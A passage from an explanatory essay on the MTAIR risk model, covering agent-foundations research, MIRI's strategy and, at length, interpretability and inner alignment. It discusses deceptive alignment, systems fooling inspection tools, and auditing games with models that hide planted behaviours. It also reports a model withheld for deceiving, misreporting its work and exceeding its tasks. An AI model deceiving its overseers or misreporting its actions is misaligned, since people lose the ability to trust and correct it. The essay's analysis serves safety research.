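is true. Rice and Manheim add the condition that AI safety matters at all, which both sides of this debate accept. The table gives one possible set of answers.

| | Claim | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Research on making machine learning safe is not promising | True |
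| B | Even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align advanced AI | False |
| C | Researchers can find a precise theory of rationality | True |
| D | They can use it to help align advanced AI | False |
| E | Researchers can find a theory that predicts what any agent will do | Undecided |

Suppose a supporter and a critic of HRAD disagree about C, and the critic then concedes that a precise theory exists. The concession doesn't affect whether HRAD deserves priority, because D is false and so "C and D" is still false. HRAD deserves priority if and only if E is true.

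C affects the result in only one of the 16 true-or-false combinations of the other four claims, the one where A and D are true and B and E are false. A affects the result in 13 of the 16 combinations of B, C, D and E. The combinations are not equally likely, so these counts are not probabilities. Still, people can argue for a long time about realism about rationality, which mainly concerns C, without getting closer to a decision about HRAD.

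Dewey's estimates show how much A can matter. He gave mature HRAD research a 20% chance of helping significantly if there were little other alignment research, and 10% after accounting for other research. The alternative he found most promising was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, an idea he drew largely from Paul Christiano, who also proposed iterated amplification. A reader who is pessimistic about iterated amplification therefore has a reason to value HRAD more. The MTAIR model largely separates the agendas' paths, so it does not represent this comparison directly.

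The MTAIR software could easily store Rice's formula, since its diagrams already use AND, OR and NOT. But the formula is only useful if people agree on what "precise" means and on what evidence would make each claim more likely. Under the formula, finding a predictive theory is enough, though Dewey's doubt about practical use applies to that theory too.

### Two paths to lower risk

If HRAD succeeds, it lowers risk in the model mainly by helping people align HLMI ahead of time. It could also support course correction by advancing safety research far enough that AI systems can do the rest.

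The "synthesized utility function" agenda, which would give a machine a formal statement of what people value, follows the same two paths. The two agendas may depend on each other, because HRAD researchers want an architecture that they can align with some goal, and someone would still have to specify a good goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks foundational work helps mainly by stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they are open. Clearly stated problems would presumably also be easier to give to machines, so HRAD could help with automation before anyone completes a theory.

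Automation is now part of some people's plans for superintelligence. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan for a world without a global pause. The leading companies would stop just short of superintelligence and use whatever lead they have, perhaps two or six months, to do alignment research with their most advanced AI systems. Alexander considers this dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better plan for that situation. A few months would leave little time to work out which questions to ask, so earlier foundational work could be especially useful.

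### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI has largely moved away from this research. According to MIRI's own history, it concentrated on foundational mathematics between 2013 and 2018 and began exploring more engineering-heavy approaches in 2017. By 2020, its leaders doubted that its existing research would produce results in time. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

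MIRI (2024) announced in its June 2024 newsletter that it was parting ways with its Agent Foundations team. One reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development would not support the research that a pause would make time for. A member of MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations. A network called AFFINE later applied for funding on behalf of several former members and received relatively little. Demski planned to continue on his own. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he says his main question is when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties such as safety.

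MIRI now calls for a halt to AI development until someone has solved alignment. In 2025 its technical governance team announced a research agenda on an "Off Switch" for AI and drafted an international agreement to prevent premature superintelligence. Recent posts on the team's *MIRI TGT Blog* cover topics such as how to verify what people use computing power for. The autumn 2026 entries on MIRI's updates page are mostly about policy and public warnings.

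This history is evidence mainly about the model's nodes for difficulty and time. In the illustration, a halt that delays HLMI by 20 years raises the chance that HRAD succeeds from one third to one half, because HRAD would then finish before HLMI even if it took 30 years. The remaining risk is that HRAD is impossible, which more time would not change.

### Could AI do the mathematics?

AI might also shorten the research. In November 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's Claude model. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks mathematical proofs, certified it the same month in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis". Much of HRAD is mathematics, so the proof is some reason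 to expect faster progress. If AI cut the 30-year version to ten years, the illustrative chance of success would again rise to one half, provided HLMI did not also arrive sooner.

But the Riemann hypothesis has had an exact statement since 1859, and a computer could check every step of a proposed proof. In HRAD, finding the right statement is often the problem. A computer can check what follows from a definition of "what would happen if", but not whether the definition captures what people need to know about a real agent.

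Two months before the proof, Terence Tao and other Fields Medalists had objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. In "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" (September 2026), they accepted that AI can solve major problems but called this only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They were writing about mathematics, so applying their point to HRAD is an inference. Their point matters most for deconfusion, whose whole purpose is understanding. AI could help more with precise specification, where researchers with good definitions would still have a great deal to prove.

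## Interpretability: research that acts at several points

Cottier's post counts interpretability, the study of how trained models work internally, as roughly half an agenda. Iterated amplification and HRAD each have a chain of conditions ending in a node for success. Interpretability does not, because it may not be enough on its own to align HLMI and much of its value comes from improving other methods.

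People can make a model easier to understand by inspecting it after training, training it to be more understandable, or choosing an architecture (the model's basic design) that is easier to follow. These methods can work together, since an overseer who can inspect a model can also give it better feedback during training.

Better inspection would also help iterated amplification, since Hubinger's version relies on inspection to find deception. If better inspection raised the chance of inner alignment in the earlier illustration from 50% to 70%, the agenda's chance of success would rise from about 6% to about 8%. The MTAIR diagram does not represent this gain.

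### How it could help

Much of the case for interpretability as safety research comes from Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI when Hubinger described his thinking in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019). Cottier drew five benefits from that account:

- Developers get a second chance. They can examine a system before release, throw it away if it has learned something dangerous, and try again.
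- Developers who understand why their systems work can design them deliberately and foresee how they might fail.
- Careful analysis shows how much nobody understands, which could make people more concerned about HLMI.
- An overseer can give feedback on how a system reached an answer as well as on the answer.
- Good tools could persuade machine-learning researchers to care more about understanding and less about benchmark scores.

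Olah explained the third benefit with an analogy to bridges. Someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger one. After seeing an engineer analyse a structure, the same person would notice if the analysis were missing.

The first and fourth benefits can conflict. If developers train a system to look good in their tools, it may learn to fool the tools, which would make the final inspection less reliable. Olah and his co-authors had warned of this danger. Developers could reduce it by reserving some tools for the final inspection.

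Cottier's list leaves out a more radical idea, "microscope AI". Developers would train a system only to predict data, then look inside it to find out what it had learned, and people would decide how to use that knowledge. It would be like studying what Google Translate has learned about languages instead of asking it for translations. Olah doubted that microscope AI could compete with AI agents and mostly put his hopes in the other benefits of interpretability. Still, microscope AI comes closest to giving interpretability its own path in the MTAIR model, because people could learn from advanced AI without building an agent.

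Olah also accepted that interpretability probably speeds up AI capabilities. He expected that if designers who understand their systems could beat automated searches for better designs, capabilities would grow faster, but the field would also move towards systems that people understand, which he saw as the main benefit. Otherwise, he expected interpretability to do little to speed up AI, and audits would still be useful.

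### The inner alignment module

The model includes interpretability in its module on inner alignment. Cottier based this module mostly on *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a learned optimizer. Suppose developers train a system to find the exit in mazes where every door, including the exit, is red. The system may learn to search for red doors. It will do well in training, but in a maze with a green exit it will skilfully find a red door instead of the exit.

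Inner alignment fails in the model if four conditions hold:

1. HLMI contains a learned optimizer.
2. The optimizer's alignment holds only in training.
3. This imperfect alignment is not safe enough.
4. Nobody stops deployment.

The first condition depends partly on how people build HLMI. Deep learning could produce a learned optimizer, while copying a human brain into a computer would not involve this kind of training. A theoretical argument for expecting a learned optimizer is that a system that searches for solutions handles new problems better than a collection of specialised routines. This ability should matter most when the training task is very general, such as predicting the next word of any text. A sceptic can reply that HLMI might consist of many specialised algorithms that work well enough without this ability.

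The module then adds evidence from three analogies: present-day machine learning, firms in an economy, and humans as a product of natural selection. It combines them with a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a factor for each piece of evidence. For example, if the chance of a learned optimizer starts at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and the three analogies have factors of 2, 1.5 and 3, the odds become 9 to 4, or 69%. The method is "naive" because it treats the analogies as independent. If the firms analogy adds no evidence beyond the humans analogy, its factor drops out and the chance is only 60%.

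The second condition is less disputed. Many objectives fit the training data as well as the intended one does, and most of them lead to different behaviour outside that data.

Imperfect alignment might still be safe enough. The learned objective could be odd but harmless, or concern only what happens nearby. Christiano has argued that a sufficiently corrigible system tends to become more corrigible over time, so a small fault might correct itself before it caused a catastrophe. Deceptive alignment is the main reason to doubt that imperfect alignment would be safe enough.

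Cottier explains how deception could arise by comparing a system in training to an employee on a trial period. One employee works hard because they value hard work. A second figures out what the company wants and sincerely tries to provide it. A third does the same, but only to get the job, and plans to do as little as possible afterwards. The first has internalised the objective, the second is corrigible and the third is deceptive, but the employer can't easily tell them apart during the trial.

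The chance of deception depends on how many deceptive systems are possible, how easily training finds one, and whether it survives further training. Almost any goal can give a system a reason to deceive, whereas a corrigible system needs an accurate way to refer to what its overseers want. But a deceptive system must also care about what happens after the current round of training and understand training well enough to expect good behaviour to serve its goal. Some researchers think these requirements are easier to meet than those for corrigibility, but Cottier considers this very uncertain.

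The module's research nodes affect the third and fourth conditions. Research on objective robustness, which tries to keep a system pursuing the right objective in new situations, makes it more likely that the system internalises that objective. It also affects the chance of deception, as does interpretability research, because developers could use interpretability tools to steer training away from deceptive systems. Research on "myopic cognition" aims to build systems that pursue only the current task, and so have no reason to behave well now for a later reward. Interpretability also affects the chance that developers fail to notice that a finished system is dangerous.

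### When a tool makes things worse

Several of these nodes are "reduction factors". Cottier calls one of them a constant multiplier, but notes that a factor below 1 would increase the danger, which implies that the model divides by it. If developers have a 0.6 chance of missing a danger, dividing by a factor of 2 lowers that chance to 0.3, while dividing by 0.8 raises it to 0.75. The factor could fall below 1 if a deceptive system exploited weaknesses in the tools and developers trusted the reassuring result.

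A single factor can hide opposite effects on different kinds of dangerous system. Suppose half of the dangerous systems have ordinary faults, which developers miss 40% of the time, and half are deceptive, which they miss 80% of the time. The average is again 0.6. If developers then get tools with a factor of 2 for ordinary faults and 0.8 for deception, they will miss 20% of the ordinary faults and every deceptive system, so the average is still 0.6. The tools work well on most of the cases where anyone could check them, but they have not lowered the overall risk of missing a danger.

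Division also fails for some values. Dividing a probability of 0.6 by a factor of 0.5 would give 1.2, which is not a possible probability. Dividing the odds instead would give a probability of 0.75.

### Who stops deployment?

To stop an unsafe system, people must know about the danger and coordinate to act on it. The chance that deployment goes ahead is therefore

1 − P(aware) × P(coordinate, given awareness)

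Suppose, for illustration, that the module's first three conditions have probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6, each given the ones before it, and that people who know of the danger coordinate half the time.

| Reduction factor | Developers miss the danger | Deployment goes ahead | Inner alignment fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tools make no difference) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 25% |
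| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 33% |

The value of interpretability depends heavily on whether anyone acts on the results. Tools that halve the chance of missing the danger lower the risk by less than six percentage points, but if coordination were certain, they would lower it from 23% to 11%.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety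 systems, confirmed the concerns about deception and about going beyond the task.

This case is encouraging, but it was easier than the one in the MTAIR module. OpenAI could withhold its own product without anyone else's agreement. It also gave up little by doing so, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, "AI #195", November 2026). Most importantly, GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved during testing. A deceptively aligned system would try to behave well in those tests, so developers would need another way to find the problem.

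Deployment can also be partial. Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because of its large increase in capabilities, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The MTAIR module has only one decision to stop, though it allows for a system that escapes control before release. That exception matters because companies use new models internally first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, therefore includes alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment.

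Coordination is harder when several companies can build a dangerous system. If each of five companies would hold back with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is only 0.59. Shared rules could raise that chance. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also November 2026) proposes a starting point for common safety standards. Interpretability could help if rival companies trusted the same evidence of danger.

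### How much understanding is enough?

Cottier lists four cruxes for whether interpretability will help align HLMI. The deepest is the "hard problem" of saying what it means to understand a model well enough to rule out deception and avoid Goodhart's law. Researchers seem to agree that tools will not solve this problem completely, but disagree about how much progress the tools will make possible.

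Olah, who was unusually optimistic, thought that people could eventually turn a neural network into readable code, even if it was as long as the Linux operating system's. Evan R. Murphy, who commented on Cottier's post, was writing a longer analysis of seven scenarios in which interpretability helps solve alignment. He concluded that interpretability was probably the best resource for inner alignment, but the most promising scenarios needed nearly perfect tools, which researchers had barely begun to develop.

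Some researchers have since lowered their aims. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had worked on sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's internal activity into features that people can try to label. In "Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks" (March 2025), the team tried to use these features to recognise harmful requests in unfamiliar situations. A much simpler method worked better, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Later that year, the team described a "pragmatic" approach that puts measurable progress on practical problems ahead of a complete account of how a model works.

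Researchers can measure practical progress with an auditing game. In an early version that Hubinger described, one researcher changed an image classifier so that, for example, it labelled pictures with both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another had to find the change using only interpretability tools. In recent versions, the auditor is an AI agent, and the target is a language model with a hidden behaviour. White-box tools let the auditor look inside the target, while black-box tools only let it study what the target writes.

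In *AuditBench* (2026), white-box tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and then learned to hide it. The chance of missing the behaviour fell from 59.8% to 53.1%, a reduction factor of about 1.13. On models that had learned from example conversations, white-box tools made little difference. The best black-box tools did better than any white-box tool.

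Part of the difficulty is that an auditor can learn a lot by asking the model questions. *Pando* (2026) controls for this with language models trained to follow simple decision rules. Some of the models explain their decisions truthfully, while others give misleading explanations or none. When the explanations were truthful, questioning a model worked at least as well as every white-box method. Examining a model's internals helped only when the method identified the features that the decision depended on, and most methods did not.

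These results make it hard to be confident that current tools would catch a deceptive HLMI. They may also be a poor guide to natural faults, because researchers planted the behaviours through narrow extra training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses the same kind of test but warns that results can vary with how the target was trained and that success may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

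### Could tools hide the flaws?

Another crux is whether interpretability makes the remaining flaws harder to find. If developers repeatedly remove whatever their tools detect, they may be left with the flaws the tools miss. This is the extreme case of a reduction factor below 1, and Cottier was unsure whether anyone's overall view depended on it.

A tool can do harm even if the target isn't trying to exploit it. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models that handled clinical questions and asked an AI auditor to identify the biases. All three white-box tools helped the auditor find racial bias. But steering, which changes a model's internal activity to see how its answers change, lowered the recovery score for age bias by 0.21. If that score were a success rate starting at 0.5, the reduction factor would be about 0.7.

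The drop may be partly because each use of a white-box tool took two of the auditor's turns, so an unhelpful tool left fewer turns for questions. The experiment did not test whether training against a tool hides flaws, so it is only indirect evidence on this crux, but it does show that a factor below 1 can occur in practice. The same researchers found that black-box auditing worked much better on models that mentioned their bias openly, with a correlation of 0.79, though a deceptive system would presumably avoid mentioning its bias.

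### Larger models and new kinds of model

Interpretability may also fail to keep up with more capable systems. Understanding a huge model might take too much labour, or the model might use concepts that no person has. Olah expected very simple models to be easy to understand and somewhat larger ones to be confusing, because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts. He expected better models to become clearer, as he had seen in image classifiers, until they pass human level and their concepts become alien. Hubinger thought an overseer with AI help might still understand such models.

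The labour problem looks less serious than it did in 2021, since AI agents now carry out audits. There is also some evidence that people can still recognise concepts in very capable models. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a sparse autoencoder with features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". But a list of features that people can name is weak evidence about how much of the model relies on concepts they would not recognise.

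Anthropic has also tried such methods on a problem close to deceptive alignment. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that Anthropic looked in the model's internal activity for signs that it had recognised a test without saying so, then suppressed those signs to see whether its behaviour changed. This check doesn't depend on the model's own statements, but it works only to the extent that developers have found the right internal signals.

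Cottier's remaining crux is whether today's tools will work on the kind of system HLMI turns out to be. Olah raised this worry when much of his work was on image classifiers. The basic approach has since transferred to language models. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas led to the answer "Austin", and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

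Even among language models, a tool that works on one may fail on another. AuditBench found this when it changed only how the models had acquired their hidden behaviour. HLMI could differ from today's models far more than these test models differ from each other. Developers would then need to retest their tools on it, and if it were deceptive, they might not know which faults the tools should find.
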